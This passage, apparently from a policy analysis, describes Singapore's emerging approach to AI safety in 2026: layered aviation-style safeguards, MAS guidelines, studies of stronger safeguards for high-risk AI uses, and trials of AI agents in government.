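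Singapore seems to be moving towards a combination of approaches. In September, Teo suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with several layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Her approach to AI threats includes stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*).

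On 6 October, the day before MAS issued its guidelines, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering stronger safeguards for these uses because AI systems are becoming more autonomous. The next day, a senior minister of state said the government was also strengthening its frameworks for AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

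The emphasis on "uses" suggests that the safeguards under study may mainly concern organisations that deploy AI, as MAS's guidelines do. They could fill an important gap among employers and hospitals, whose AI no inspector regularly examines. They would have much less effect on a test inside a laboratory in San Francisco. Singapore has little power over such a laboratory anyway, and Teo accepts that no country can handle AI safety alone.
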